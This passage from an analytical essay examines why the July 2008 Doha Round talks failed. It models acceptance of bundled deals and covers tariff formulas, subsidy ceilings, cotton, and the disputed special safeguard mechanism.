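Z lost from the package because it had much to lose on one subject and little to gain on the others. With more subjects, such losses might average out. Suppose a member's gain on each subject follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that gains on different subjects are independent. For a bundle of m subjects, the expected total is mμ, while the standard deviation of the total is only σ√m. The member accepts if its total is above zero, so

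probability of acceptance = Φ(μ√m / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the number in brackets. If the average gain is a fifth of the standard deviation, the member accepts a single subject 58% of the time and a bundle of a hundred 98% of the time.

If the average is negative, bundling makes refusal more likely, because a member that usually loses on individual subjects becomes almost certain to lose overall. Many developing countries believed this had happened to them in the Uruguay Round. In the last column of the table, any two subjects have a modest correlation of 0.1 instead of being independent.

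| Subjects in the bundle | μ/σ = 0.2 | μ/σ = −0.2 | μ/σ = 0.2, subjects correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% | 68% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% | 73% |

It is unrealistic to treat the subjects as independent, because a member's losses tend to have a common cause. A government with millions of poor farmers will dislike tariff cuts on rice, dairy products and cotton for much the same reason, so adding more farm products does little to spread its risk. With the correlation in the table, adding subjects could never raise the chance of acceptance above 74%. Averaging also helps less when one subject has unusually high stakes, as agriculture roughly did in the Doha Round. If one of a hundred independent subjects had the same mean as the others but ten times their standard deviation, the chance of acceptance would fall from the 98% in the table to 92%.

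The need for consensus makes agreement harder still. The WTO had roughly 153 members in 2008. If each of 153 members accepts a deal with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that all accept is 0.99^153, or about 21%. For an even chance of unanimity, each member would have to accept with a probability of about 99.5%. At the favourable ratio of 0.2, reaching that probability would take a bundle of around 170 independent subjects.

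Members do not decide independently either, which partly helps agreement. If the 153 members voted as ten solid blocs, each with a 99% chance of accepting, all ten would accept about 90% of the time. But a bloc that refuses is harder to satisfy than a single small country, because exempting forty members takes away much more of what exporters hoped to gain.

An exemption raises the average gain per subject for the member that receives it and lowers it for members that wanted to sell to that member. If other members' exemptions halved that average for a government, its chance of accepting a package of a hundred independent subjects would fall from 98% to 84%. A chairman who adds exemptions to win over the last few objectors may therefore lose members that had already accepted.

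If winners could freely compensate losers through side payments, only the combined gain would have to be positive. With 153 members, a hundred independent subjects and the same ratio of 0.2, a positive combined gain is practically certain. The WTO had no fund for compensating losers on this scale, although Wolfe notes that developing countries used the single undertaking to negotiate Aid for Trade, money to build their capacity to trade, alongside new obligations. Compensation also requires knowing who loses and by how much, and a government that expects payment has an incentive to exaggerate its losses.

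### Making exaggeration costly

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) proved that bundling can, under certain conditions, remove the advantage of exaggerating. In their first example, two people must choose between options a and b. Each prefers one option either mildly (counted as 1) or strongly (counted as 2), and each person's four possible preferences are equally likely. When the two disagree, the person who cares more should win. But if there is only one decision, both will say they care strongly, so the best they can do is vote and toss a coin to break a tie. They disagree half the time, their preferences differ in strength in half of those cases, and the coin then picks the wrong person half the time, so one decision in eight goes to the person who cares less.

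Now suppose they face a hundred such decisions together, and the rules fix how many times each person can give each answer. Each must report a strong preference for a on 25 decisions, a mild preference for a on another 25, and the same for b. Anyone who exaggerates on one decision must understate a preference on another, so the best strategy is to report strong preferences where they are real. A few false answers remain, because nobody's true preferences will divide exactly into quarters. Their share shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so a hundredfold increase in K cuts it to about a tenth.

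The general theorem applies to any kind of collective decision and needs no cash payments. The target outcome must be one where no person could do better on average without making another worse off. As the number of linked decisions grows, every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing strategy alone) comes close to that target. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original *Econometrica* paper's definition of truthful reporting, but the theorem still holds. Cohn showed in *A note on linked bargaining* that a refined version of the method approaches the efficient result much faster when one buyer bargains with one seller.

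Jackson and Sonnenschein also let participants refuse the outcome. After everyone has reported, each person accepts or rejects the entire set of results, and one rejection restores the status quo on every decision. This is very close to a single undertaking under consensus. A refusal is always possible. In their example, a seller facing 500 linked bargains might by bad luck value the goods highly in every one and prefer to keep them all. But if each participant gains on average, such cases become rarer as the number of decisions grows, and the probability that everyone accepts approaches 100%.

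This is the best theoretical argument for the single undertaking, and also an argument against exemptions. The proof fails if participants may opt out of one decision at a time, because someone could misreport selectively and then withdraw from any decision that turned out badly. The exemption in the example with X, Y and Z did no such harm because everyone knew Z's losses, but if members don't know each other's losses, any of them can claim to be in Z's position.

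A trade round is far from meeting the theorem's conditions, however. The theorem concerns many copies of one decision, with values that are independent across decisions and people. It assumes that each participant's values for different decisions add up, and that the rule-maker knows how often each preference should occur, which it needs to know to set the budgets. The number of decisions also has to grow while the number of participants stays the same. If each of the Doha Round's seven negotiating groups counts as one subject, the acceptance formula with a ratio of 0.2 gives each member a 70% chance of accepting, and the chance that 153 independent members all accept is practically zero. Each group dealt with many separate questions, which improves the odds, but those questions were closely related.

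### Packages that nobody can evaluate

In all these models, governments know what a deal is worth to them, but Wolfe's interviews in Geneva suggest that many did not. Even the largest and most capable delegations from developing countries admitted they were unsure what they would be left with if the talks failed. Many delegates found the farm proposals too technical to understand, and when someone explained the details, they said they could not explain them to their ministers. Some members could model the effects of a tariff formula, but nobody could predict the effects of the whole round.

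Members also disagreed on how to compare one part of the package with another. In 2005 ministers called for a "comparably high level of ambition" in opening markets for farm and industrial goods. The chairman of the industrial talks later reported that members had no common method for measuring the balance between the two, and that each insisted on judging it according to its own interests.

This complexity makes even a good package harder to accept. A cautious government may want a margin of safety in case its estimates are wrong. If it accepts a bundle of a hundred subjects only when its estimated total gain is at least one standard deviation above zero, its chance of accepting the same deal falls from 98% to 84%.

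Yet complexity can help a package win agreement. Wolfe observes that in the Uruguay Round the single undertaking made it hard for any government to judge the whole agreement by one part. Many developing countries then accepted rules they barely understood and could not afford to carry out. They entered the Doha Round determined not to let that happen again.

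## What was being exchanged in 2008, and what it was worth

The main exchange proposed in July 2008 was still farm reform in rich countries for lower industrial tariffs in larger developing ones such as Brazil, China and India. Rich countries also wanted more open services markets, and India wanted its professionals to be able to work abroad temporarily. The exchange was hard to value because both sides mostly offered to lower legal ceilings on tariffs and subsidies, many of which were well above what governments actually charged or spent.

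### The tariff formula and its exemptions

In the Swiss formula, the size of the cut depends on the coefficient A. The South Centre's *The WTO's July 2008 Mini-Ministerial* (2008) reproduces the figures in the Friday package, the one-page compromise that Lamy proposed on 25 July. Developed countries would use a coefficient of 8, and developing countries could choose 20, 22 or 25.

Suppose a developing country has bound its tariff on pumps at 40% but charges only 15%. With a coefficient of 20, the new ceiling is

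(20 × 40) / (20 + 40) = 13.3%

so customs would have to lower the duty by 1.7 percentage points. With a coefficient of 25 the ceiling is 15.4%, and the importer would go on paying 15%. Five points on the coefficient therefore decide whether a foreign pump maker gains anything straight away. Countries that accepted a lower coefficient could exempt more products in return. In the table, a tariff line is a single product in a country's customs schedule.

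| Coefficient | A 40% tariff becomes | Lines with half the normal cut | Or lines with no cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.3% | 14% of lines, up to 16% of imports by value | 6.5% of lines, up to 7.5% of imports |
| 22 | 14.2% | 10% of lines, up to 10% of imports | 5% of lines, up to 5% of imports |
| 25 | 15.4% | None | None |

If the country chose 20 and put pumps among the products with half the normal cut, the ceiling would fall only to 26.7% and the duty would not change.

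The about 40 members that would have applied the formula accounted for close to 90% of world trade in industrial goods, according to the WTO's *The May 2008 NAMA Modalities Text Made Simple* (2008). The 32 poorest members would have made no cuts, and another 43 would have had special terms. Under the July terms listed in the Indian Department of Commerce's *Brief Summary on How Negotiations Progressed Since The Doha Ministerial Declaration*, developed countries would have phased in their cuts over five years and developing countries over ten.

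Developing countries had a serious complaint about the formula. The percentage by which it cuts a tariff is

old tariff / (A + old tariff)

which depends only on how high the tariff is relative to the coefficient. A country using 20 therefore makes a smaller percentage cut than a country using 8 only if its tariff is less than two and a half times as high. Most tariffs in the larger developing countries were higher than that. South Centre's *Comments to the Chairman's Draft NAMA Modalities* (2007) applied a coefficient of 8 to the average American and European industrial tariffs, 3.2% and 3.9%, and arrived at cuts of 29% and 33%. For the NAMA-11 countries, the South Centre put the average cut at close to 60%. It argued that this broke the promise of "less than full reciprocity", and Grammling (2008), in *Major setback for WTO's Doha Round*, drew the same conclusion.

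Don Stephenson, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the industrial talks, set out the opposing view in the WTO's *Chairman's Introduction to the Draft NAMA Modalities* (2007). Some members thought the promise of less than full reciprocity applied to the outcome as a whole, including the exemptions, and that cuts in applied tariffs and in unusually high tariffs should count too. The highest American industrial tariff in the South Centre's calculation would have dropped from 48% to 6.9%. The ministers' wording, less than full reciprocity "in reduction commitments", favours the developing countries' reading, but Stephenson pointed out that members had never agreed on a definition of reciprocity.

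### Sectorals and the anti-concentration clause

American and European exporters feared that the exemptions would cover the products they most wanted to sell, so their governments pressed for two additions to the formula.

Sectorals are agreements to cut tariffs in one industry well below the level the formula gives, in some cases to zero. Negotiators were working on 13, for industries including chemicals, cars, toys and bicycles. The MFN rule would extend the lower tariffs to countries that stayed out, so before committing themselves, participants wanted a critical mass of countries that together covered most of the trade in a sector.

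Ministers had agreed in Hong Kong in 2005 that participation in sectorals would be "on a non-mandatory basis", but the United States and the EU wanted the larger developing countries to join at least two or three. Under Lamy's compromise, the countries listed in an undisclosed annex would have had to negotiate the terms of at least two sectorals, and developing countries that joined one could have used a higher coefficient in the formula. In Reuters' *China takes firm line on WTO proposals* (2008), Lu Xiankun of China's WTO mission objected that rich countries had given priority to machinery, chemicals and cars, in which they had a large export advantage. Some developing countries wanted to protect their car industries, so a sectoral on cars would have undone much of what the exemptions gave them. In December, the next chairman of the industrial talks told members in a text published by the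 WTO (2008) that they were still far from a consensus on sectorals.

The anti-concentration clause restricted where a country could use its exemptions. Customs authorities classify goods by the chapters of the Harmonised System, which correspond roughly to industries. Members had already agreed not to exempt whole chapters, but a government could comply by applying the full tariff cut to a single product. Lamy proposed that governments apply the full cut to at least 20% of the tariff lines in each chapter, covering at least 9% of the chapter's imports by value. In a chapter of 100 lines, a government could then exempt at most 80 instead of 99.

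Third World Network reported that the Americans and Europeans told other members in July that exemptions had grown a great deal in recent months and that they needed the clause to offset this. Japan wanted half of each chapter exposed. Ismail, for South Africa, complained that Stephenson had introduced the clause only in May, very late in the round. Argentina, Brazil, China and India also rejected it, because they believed they had already won the freedom to choose their exemptions.

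### Subsidy ceilings and subsidy spending

The American subsidy offer raised the same problem of ceilings. The United States would cut its limit on "overall trade-distorting domestic support", a new total that combined three kinds of farm payment. The WTO's *Unofficial Guide to the Revised Draft Modalities* (2008) explains the calculation. Negotiators started with the existing American limit of $19.1 billion on the most distorting payments, known as the Amber Box. They then added allowances, based on the value of farm output, for small payments exempt from that limit and for "Blue Box" payments, which come with conditions such as limits on production. The total was $48.2 billion, so the negotiators had partly created the ceiling from which the United States would make its cut.

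In 2005 the United States had offered to lower this ceiling to $22.5 billion, according to *Remarks by US Trade Representative Susan C. Schwab* (2008). On 22 July 2008 Schwab offered $15 billion. Lamy's compromise called for a 70% cut, which would have lowered the ceiling to about $14.5 billion. An American official told Reuters that the offer was still $15 billion and that any further flexibility depended on the entire package (*WTO asks U.S. to lower farm subsidy ceiling further*, 2008).

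Actual US subsidy spending was only $7–8 billion a year. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, reported that Indian and Brazilian negotiators dismissed the offer as meaningless for this reason. India's commerce minister, Kamal Nath, had said in June that the Americans could have a deal if they cut their subsidies by a single dollar.

Schwab answered that spending had been above $15 billion in seven of the previous ten years and had averaged about $17 billion, according to a press report republished by the Canadian think tank AIMS. In *World Trade Organization talks in Geneva* (2008), Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, called the offer a major proposal and objected to a reported Indian comment that it did not pass the "laugh test".

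Both sets of figures can be right, because some American subsidies rise when crop prices fall, and food prices had recently soared. A ceiling of $14.5 billion would have required no cut in the previous year's spending, but it was about $2.5 billion below the ten-year average. The ceiling had some value as insurance against a return of low prices, but how much depended on how likely governments thought low prices were, and in 2008 many of them were worried about expensive food.

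Other parts of the draft affected the value of this insurance. The draft would have cut the separate Amber Box limit from $19.1 billion to $7.6 billion and capped support for individual products, so the United States might have had to change some programmes even if its total spending stayed below the ceiling. But payments in the "Green Box", which members treat as distorting trade little or not at all, would have remained unlimited. Nath put these at another $50 billion and said the Americans classified them arbitrarily. Khor (2008) reported in *Agriculture* that the United States also wanted protection from legal challenges to its farm support at the WTO. That would have removed a remedy that had worked in 2004, when WTO judges ruled against American cotton subsidies.

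The EU's offer was larger on paper. Its ceiling would have fallen by 80%, from €110.3 billion to about €22 billion. It also offered to cut its farm tariffs by 60% on average instead of 54%, though with exceptions for sensitive products.

Each side valued cuts to its own ceilings more than cuts to the other's. The United States wanted credit for a subsidy limit set at roughly twice its current spending, but it also wanted developing countries to cut bound tariffs far enough to lower applied tariffs. The EU's trade commissioner, Peter Mandelson, likewise demanded "new market access in practice". Many developing countries wanted credit for lowering bound tariffs that were higher than the duties they charged, but gave the Americans none for lowering a subsidy ceiling that was also above actual spending. In 2007 Stephenson had rejected the claim that such tariff cuts were worthless, because exporters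 always asked for assurance against future increases. By the same reasoning, the American offer had some value.

China was in a better position to complain. On 28 July its ambassador, Sun Zhenyu, told the other members that China would cut the industrial tariffs it actually charged by about 30%, while the proposed ceiling on American support was about double actual support. The Chinese figure is plausible. With a coefficient of 20, the formula cuts a tariff of 8.6% by 30%, and importers get the full cut if the bound and applied rates are the same. The Americans, however, thought emerging economies were offering only modest market opening, and the exemptions would have let China make smaller cuts in some industries that mattered to foreign exporters.

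### Comparable ambition, with no agreed measure

In paragraph 24 of the WTO's Hong Kong Declaration of December 2005, ministers called for comparable ambition in farm and industrial goods. Negotiators were to achieve it in a "balanced and proportionate manner", consistent with special treatment for developing countries.

The paragraph covers only market access. It contains no rule for weighing a subsidy ceiling in dollars against an industrial tariff in per cent, although the United States was proposing that trade to Brazil and India. Even for tariffs alone, the result depends on which measure is used. The table compares rich countries with the developing countries that would have applied the industrial formula.

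| Measure | Rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Average cut in industrial tariffs | 29–33% (United States and EU) | Close to 60% (NAMA-11) |
| Average bound industrial tariff afterwards | Below 3% | 11–12% |
| Highest industrial tariff afterwards, without exemptions | Below 8% | Below 20–25% |
| Average cut in farm tariffs | At least 54% | At most 36% |

India could point to the first row and the United States to the second. If "comparable" meant equal percentage cuts, the cuts to rich countries' farm tariffs and to the NAMA-11's industrial tariffs would have been fairly close. But an exporter facing a 12% duty cares little how high the ceiling on that duty used to be.

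Stephenson admitted in 2007 that members had no agreed way of choosing among such measures and had told him not to judge the balance for them. Governments had also failed to agree on a definition of reciprocity in earlier rounds, because each used its own measure, usually the extra exports it expected. One member told Stephenson, "I don't export averages." If members found the farm offer too small, he advised them to ask for more in agriculture instead of offering less in industry. The NAMA-11 thought this reversed the round's priorities. Third World Network's *NAMA draft comes under heavy fire at WTO* (2007) reports that the group accused him of undermining the Hong Kong bargain and asking developing countries to make large concessions in return for reforms in agriculture.

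### Who expected to gain and who to lose

In 2006 Lamy, the director-general, promoted the round as worth two to three times the Uruguay Round "as originally defined", measured by market access (quoted in Das 2008, *Suspension of the Doha Round of Multilateral Negotiations*). Economists who simulated its effects were less encouraging about how the gains would be shared. Such simulations calculate prices, production and trade with and without a set of tariff and subsidy cuts, then compare each country's income in the two cases.

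The South Centre cites two of these studies. Anderson and Martin, working for the World Bank in 2005, concluded that Bangladesh and many African countries were likely to lose. According to the South Centre, the Bank expected gains for only a few large developing countries. In a 2006 study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sandra Polaski challenged the common view that farm reform was the key to a development round. She found that farm reform would benefit a relatively small group of developing countries, and that most African countries would lose from freer trade in manufactures.

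The poorest countries could lose without cutting their own tariffs. Suppose a shirt from Bangladesh enters a rich market duty-free while a competitor's is charged 12%. With a coefficient of 8, the competitor's duty would drop to 4.8%. On a $10 shirt, Bangladesh's advantage would shrink from $1.20 to 48 cents. Farm reform could also hurt countries that import much of their food, because rich countries' subsidies keep world prices down. Farmers in those countries might gain from higher prices, so some of the rural poor could be better off even if the country as a whole lost.

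Both studies came out before negotiators had settled on the 2008 figures, so they show the likely pattern of gains and losses rather than the value of Lamy's package. Simulations also usually start from applied tariffs, so a lower ceiling that leaves the duty unchanged adds nothing to the estimated gains, even though it protects exporters against a later increase. The models are therefore a poor test of what the new ceilings were worth. The finding about preferences is more robust because it depends on duties that importers actually pay.

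The drafts included special terms for countries whose trade preferences would lose value. According to the South Centre, most developing countries supported finishing the round although they saw no clear gains in it. India was more sceptical. It was on the defensive in agriculture and industrial goods, faced an election by May 2009 and had little to gain except in services.

### Cotton

Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, the four West African countries that led the campaign on cotton, cared most about how far the United States would cut its cotton subsidies. Ministers had promised in Hong Kong to cut support for cotton by more, and sooner, than the general formula required. African governments and their allies had proposed a formula for this in March 2006, but the United States never made a counter-offer.

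The promise was to cut cotton subsidies more deeply than subsidies in general, which gave the Americans a reason to wait. Negotiators told the cotton countries that the general cut had to be settled first. These countries had little else to bargain with, and their main demand was left until last. During the July meeting the EU refused to bring its cotton support below €272 million, and ministers never reached substantive negotiations on cotton.

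Some delegates suspected that the United States preferred to let the talks fail over the safeguard for developing countries rather than refuse African countries on cotton. The South Centre thinks they had good reason to suspect this. The United States had a motive, since its new farm law protected cotton growers and cotton states were politically important to the governing Republicans. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the United States had objected to the safeguard for other reasons long before July.

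### Paying twice

The new farm law also made other governments doubt whether American negotiators could deliver what they offered. Congress passed it over President Bush's veto in May 2008, authorising spending of up to $307 billion over five years. Much of this was support for producers, which would rise if prices fell. In a press report republished by Global Policy Forum, Schwab called the $15 billion offer a "major move, taken in good faith". But Congress might have had to change the law it had just passed to keep support within that ceiling when prices were low.

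Because Trade Promotion Authority had lapsed in June 2007, members of Congress could also demand changes to a finished deal. The South Centre explains that the large developing countries feared having to "pay twice", first making their maximum concessions to get an American promise and then making more to get Congress to honour it.

Suppose India can accept no coefficient below 20 and agrees to 20 in return for an American subsidy ceiling of $14.5 billion. Congress then insists on 18, so India has to go below its limit or lose the subsidy cut it thought it had secured. If India expects this, it will offer only 22 in Geneva and keep the rest in reserve. The American negotiator then has less to show farmers and manufacturers at home, and Congress becomes more likely to ask for changes. As a result, the two governments may not reach a deal at 20 even if both want it.

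Services posed a similar difficulty. At a conference on 26 July, ministers indicated what they might later offer, without committing themselves, and Grammling reports that both rich and developing countries were pleased with the results. India was mainly interested in temporary work abroad. Nath spoke well of the meeting but noted that an American promise of more visas for foreign professionals would need Congress's approval, because the trade representative had no power over immigration. India had also wanted the conference earlier in the week, so that it could adjust its position on other subjects based on what it heard.

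The lapse of US trade promotion authority was a reason for caution, but it did not have to prevent a deal in July 2008. Ministers were still negotiating modalities, and Congress could have renewed the authority before anyone signed a final agreement. Every government in Geneva knew the authority had expired a year earlier, but according to the South Centre, nobody there addressed the problem openly.

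## The special safeguard mechanism and the numbers in dispute

Governments complained about the tariff coefficients and subsidy ceilings in Lamy's package but kept negotiating over them. They broke off talks over the special safeguard mechanism (SSM), a farm safeguard for developing countries. Ministers had already promised such a mechanism in Hong Kong in 2005, but governments disagreed about whether a developing country could use it to raise a tariff above its pre-Doha bound rate, and about how large an import surge would justify doing so.

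### The safeguard some members already had

In the Uruguay Round, governments agreed to convert import quotas and similar barriers on farm goods into tariffs. A government that did so could reserve the right to charge an extra duty on the products concerned if imports surged or became very cheap. This right is called the special agricultural safeguard (SSG). Unlike the WTO's ordinary safeguard, it does not require proof that imports have injured domestic producers.

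The United States explained the rules to other members in the WTO's *Tariff Implementation Issues* (2021). A member can act once imports exceed a trigger of between 105% and 125% of their average over the previous three years. The trigger is lowest for products where imports make up a large share of the country's consumption. The extra duty can be up to a third of the ordinary one and must end by the end of the year. A member that charges its full bound tariff of 60% can therefore charge up to 80%. Members can also act against single shipments priced more than 10% below the 1986–88 average.

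The South Centre's *The Volume-Based Special Safeguard Mechanism (SSM)* (2013) counts 38 members with this right, 22 of them developing countries. India and China do not have it. Many developing countries did not qualify because they had declared maximum tariffs in the Uruguay Round instead of converting their quotas. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization called it an anomaly that many vulnerable developing countries lacked a safeguard that other members had.

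Third World Network complained in 2008 that some developed countries had used the SSG hundreds of times. Most members entitled to use it have done so rarely or never. By the US count, only eight members used it between 2009 and 2018, with Barbados, Taiwan and the United States using it most often. The EU used the price-based version. Year after year, it also declared the volume-based version "operational" for some fruit and vegetables but did not invoke it.

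### How the new mechanism would work

Crawford Falconer, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired the farm talks, included a version of the SSM in the draft modalities that the WTO (2008) circulated on 10 July.

Under the draft, any developing country could use the safeguard for any farm product. The country would compare the current year's imports with "base imports", the average of the three preceding years. The size of the surge would determine the extra duty, or remedy, it could charge.

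| Imports as a share of base imports | Maximum extra duty (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|
| Above 110%, up to 115% | 25% of the bound tariff, or 25 percentage points |
| Above 115%, up to 135% | 40% of the bound tariff, or 40 percentage points |
| Above 135% | 50% of the bound tariff, or 50 percentage points |

For any bound tariff below 100%, the percentage points are the higher figure. A government could keep the duty for up to 12 months or, for a seasonal product, for six months or the length of the season. After two consecutive periods, it had to wait two more before imposing the duty again. It could not charge the duty on shipments already on their way or on imports within a tariff quota, a fixed quantity that enters at a lower rate.

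The price version applied to each shipment separately. Suppose wheat has cost an importing country an average of $200 a tonne over the past three years. The trigger price is 85% of that, or $170. If a shipment arrives at $150, customs can charge an extra duty of up to 85% of the $20 difference, or $17. Under the SSG's scale, a shipment 25% below a reference price of $200 attracts an extra duty of only $9. A government could not use both versions of the SSM on the same product at once, and was not normally supposed to use the price version if import volumes were clearly falling.

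Paragraph 133 of the draft limited these remedies by making the pre-Doha bound tariff the ceiling for most developing countries. The safeguard could therefore only suspend tariff cuts made in the Doha Round. Montemayor (2008) illustrates this in *How Will the May 2008 “Modalities” Text Affect Access to the Special Safeguard Mechanism* with a country that cuts an 80% bound tariff by 15% over eight years, or 1.5 percentage points a year. If imports surge in the first year, it can raise the duty by at most 1.5 points, even if the table allows more. By the eighth year, the limit is 12 points.

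Under the draft's exceptions, the least developed countries could exceed their old ceilings by 40 percentage points or 40% of the bound tariff. For most other developing countries, a passage in square brackets allowed an excess of 15 points or 15% on two to six products at a time. Square brackets mark text that members have not agreed on, and the July dispute grew out of this passage.

### The competing terms

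According to *The botched Doha Round negotiations on a Special Safeguard Mechanism* (2009), by the American trade economist Robert Baldwin, India wanted to be free to raise duties as far as it thought necessary to protect its farmers' livelihoods, while the United States did not want tariffs to rise above the levels agreed in the Uruguay Round. In the Friday package, Lamy proposed letting countries exceed that ceiling only after a very large import surge. Susan Schwab accepted that threshold and Kamal Nath rejected it. The G33 and its allies made a counter-offer two days later, and Lamy then tried a version without numbers.

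The table shows when each version would have let an ordinary developing country exceed its pre-Doha ceiling, and by how much. The figures for the Friday package and the G33's offer come from *Potential Implications of a Special Safeguard Mechanism in the World Trade Organization* (Hertel, Martin and Leister, 2010). The December terms come from the WTO's *Revised Draft Modalities for Agriculture Special Safeguard Mechanism* (2008).

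| Version | Condition for exceeding the ceiling | Maximum excess | Products covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman's draft, 10 July, general rule | Not allowed | None | None |
| Same draft, bracketed exception | Imports above 110% of base | 15% or 15 points | 2 to 6 products |
| Friday package, 25 July | Imports above 140%, with prices normally falling | 15% or 15 points | 2.5% of tariff lines |
| G33 and allies, 27 July | Imports above 110% | 30% or 30 points | 7% of tariff lines |
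| "Demonstrable harm" version | Neutral experts find that imports are harming poor farmers | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| December paper | Imports above 120%, with domestic prices normally falling | One-third of the tariff or 8 points; above 140%, one-half or 12 points | 2.5% of tariff lines |

The July compromise already included the 2.5% limit, which Baldwin treats as new in December. The limit would have let a country with 800 farm tariff lines exceed its ceiling on 20 of them at a time, compared with 56 under the G33's offer.

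The G33 had moved a long way to reach that position. *Analysis of the SSM Text of the Chair's Agriculture Modalities Paper* (Khor 2008) reports that in May the group was still asking for a first trigger at 105% and extra duties of up to 100% of the bound tariff or 60 percentage points. At the other extreme, an option in an earlier draft that year set the first trigger at 135%.

Suppose a developing country imports an average of 100,000 tonnes of a grain a year. Its bound tariff is 60%, it charges the full rate, and the round has not cut that tariff. The next table gives the highest total duty the country could charge in a year when imports reach 130,000 or 145,000 tonnes, assuming it meets any price test and has not used up its quota of products. The first row shows what a member with SSG rights could charge if consumption is steady.

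| Rule | Imports of 130,000 tonnes | Imports of 145,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Existing SSG | 80% | 80% |
| Chairman's draft, general rule | 60% | 60% |
| Chairman's draft, bracketed exception | 75% | 75% |
| Friday package | 60% | 75% |
| G33 and allies | 90% | 90% |
| "Demonstrable harm" version | Depends on the experts | Depends on the experts |
| December paper | 80% | 90% |

The Friday package would have given this country less than the SSG already gave Japan or the United States on the products they had reserved. But at 145,000 tonnes, the package and the G33's offer differ less in final price than in tariff rate. Grain worth $100 would cost $175 after duty under the package and $190 under the offer, about 9% more.

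The trigger mattered more. If the imports of 130,000 and 145,000 tonnes come in successive years, the base for the second year rises to 110,000 tonnes because it includes the first surge. The 145,000 tonnes are then only 132% of the base. Imports have grown by 45% in two years without reaching Lamy's trigger.

If the round had instead cut this tariff to 40%, the country could have raised it back to 60% under the chairman's draft once imports passed 110% of the base, without an exception. The dispute therefore concerned products whose tariffs would fall little or not at all, and products in the first years of a phased cut.

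### The exporters' case

Exporters had bargained for the pre-Doha tariff ceilings in the Uruguay Round and did not want to bargain for them again. If importers could exceed those ceilings, a round meant to open farm markets might leave some tariffs higher than before. Baldwin adds that the United States hoped to sell more food to developing countries as their incomes grew, and that India's terms would have made the agreed tariff cuts much less credible.

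Ordinary import growth would also have set off a low trigger. As Hertel and colleagues point out, if imports grow by 5% a year, each year's imports are more than 10% above the average of the previous three. They would pass a 110% trigger every year without any surge. The limit on consecutive use would have kept a country from charging the duty permanently, but the country could still have charged it half the time. To pass a 120% trigger every year, imports would have to grow by almost 10% annually, and to pass 140% by about 19%.

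Baldwin checked how often India would have qualified between 2004 and 2007, using its imports of 14 farm products. In 17 of 56 cases, or 30%, imports were at least 110% of the average for the three preceding years. Baldwin could compare the increase with domestic consumption in eight of these cases. In four, it was less than 1% of consumption, too little to affect farmers much. The largest increase was in wheat imports. It equaled 7% of domestic supply, and the Indian government had caused it by building up its stocks.

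Eight cases are a small sample, but they illustrate a real defect. A 10% rise in imports adds about 1% to supply in a country that imports a tenth of its food, but about 9% in one that imports nine-tenths. The SSG allows for this by setting different triggers for different import shares, whereas the SSM used the same triggers for both.

A volume trigger also applies regardless of why imports have risen. When a drought ruins the harvest, traders import more food. Prices are already high, and a safeguard duty raises them further. Farmers with a crop to sell may gain, but the poorest people spend as much as 75% of their incomes on food, and many farmers in poor countries buy more food than they sell.

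Hertel and colleagues tried to measure this effect for wheat. They used a model of world trade in which wheat from different countries is not fully interchangeable, and applied shocks drawn from historical records to harvests in every region. They ran the model without a safeguard, then with the volume version in every developing country, and then with the price version. The table shows some of the results for China.

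| China's wheat market | Without a safeguard | With the volume safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Average imports, compared with 2001 | +41.1% | −3.3% |
| Average producer price, compared with 2001 | +3.7% | +8.4% |
| Variability of the producer price (standard deviation) | 25.0% | 30.8% |

The volume safeguard made producer prices less stable in every developing region except Argentina and part of East Asia, where they hardly changed. World wheat trade fell by 4.7 percentage points. Hertel and colleagues report that average imports fell by nearly 50% in some regions, but that is relative to 2001 imports. China's imports fell by about 31% compared with what they would have been without the safeguard. The price safeguard reduced world trade by only half a percentage point, although it also made producer prices more variable in seven of nine developing regions.

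In the model, governments use the volume safeguard whenever imports would otherwise exceed the trigger, but real governments might not. Hertel and colleagues cite an estimate by Morrison and Sharma that members had invoked the SSG only about 1% of the times they could have. They also note that a government under pressure from consumers may prefer not to tax food after a crop failure. The results therefore describe what the rules would have permitted and probably overstate what governments would have done. The results cover only one crop, for which most shocks come from the weather.

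De Gorter, Kliauga and Nassar, also cited by Hertel and colleagues, found that most uses of the safeguard by China, India, Indonesia and South Korea would have hit exports from other developing countries. The price version had a similar bias because it compared each shipment's price with the average import price. The cheapest suppliers, who tend to be poor, would have faced the highest duties.

Michael Finger objected to the whole approach in *A Special Safeguard Mechanism for Agricultural Imports* (2009), arguing that earlier safeguards worked because governments had to decide on them openly and listen to those affected, which made up for weak economic criteria. Under the SSM, a government would only have had to make a calculation and notify the WTO, within 15 days of acting if it could not do so earlier. A companion paper, *A Special Safeguard Mechanism for Agricultural Imports and the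 Management of Reform*, concludes that the formulas were a poor guide for policy.

### The G33's case

The G33's case started from the unequal treatment in the existing rules. Thirty-eight members already had a safeguard, the SSG, with lower triggers than Lamy proposed and no limit on how many eligible products they could use it for at once. In July, ministers were prepared to abolish the SSG, but only after seven years. Third World Network argued that the new mechanism was supposed to be more flexible than the SSG because it was for poorer countries, and that restricting it to a few products reversed this principle. It also reported that the G33 had written to Falconer in June to say it was "disappointed" with the May draft.

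India also had less money to support its farmers than rich countries did. Baldwin recommends subsidising farmers who lose income, which would spare consumers higher prices. That is good advice for a government that can afford it, but India would have had to support hundreds of millions of people. The United States was offering to cap its subsidies at about twice what it was then spending, so Indian farmers could expect to keep competing with subsidised crops.

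Montemayor, who worked for a Philippine farmers' federation, tested whether the safeguard would have helped. The study covered 27 products in China, Ecuador, Fiji, Indonesia, the Philippines and Senegal, mostly from 2000 to 2005. Montemayor treated each month's imports as one shipment and called a month "problematic" if imports still cost over 10% less than the same product on the domestic market after the full bound tariff. Montemayor counted the safeguard as effective if the country could use it that month and the extra duty reduced the gap to 10% or less.

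About six months in every twelve were problematic. With low triggers, high remedies and no ceiling, countries could use the safeguard in a little over two and a half of those months, and it was effective in about one and a half. Montemayor then added limits on the extra duty.

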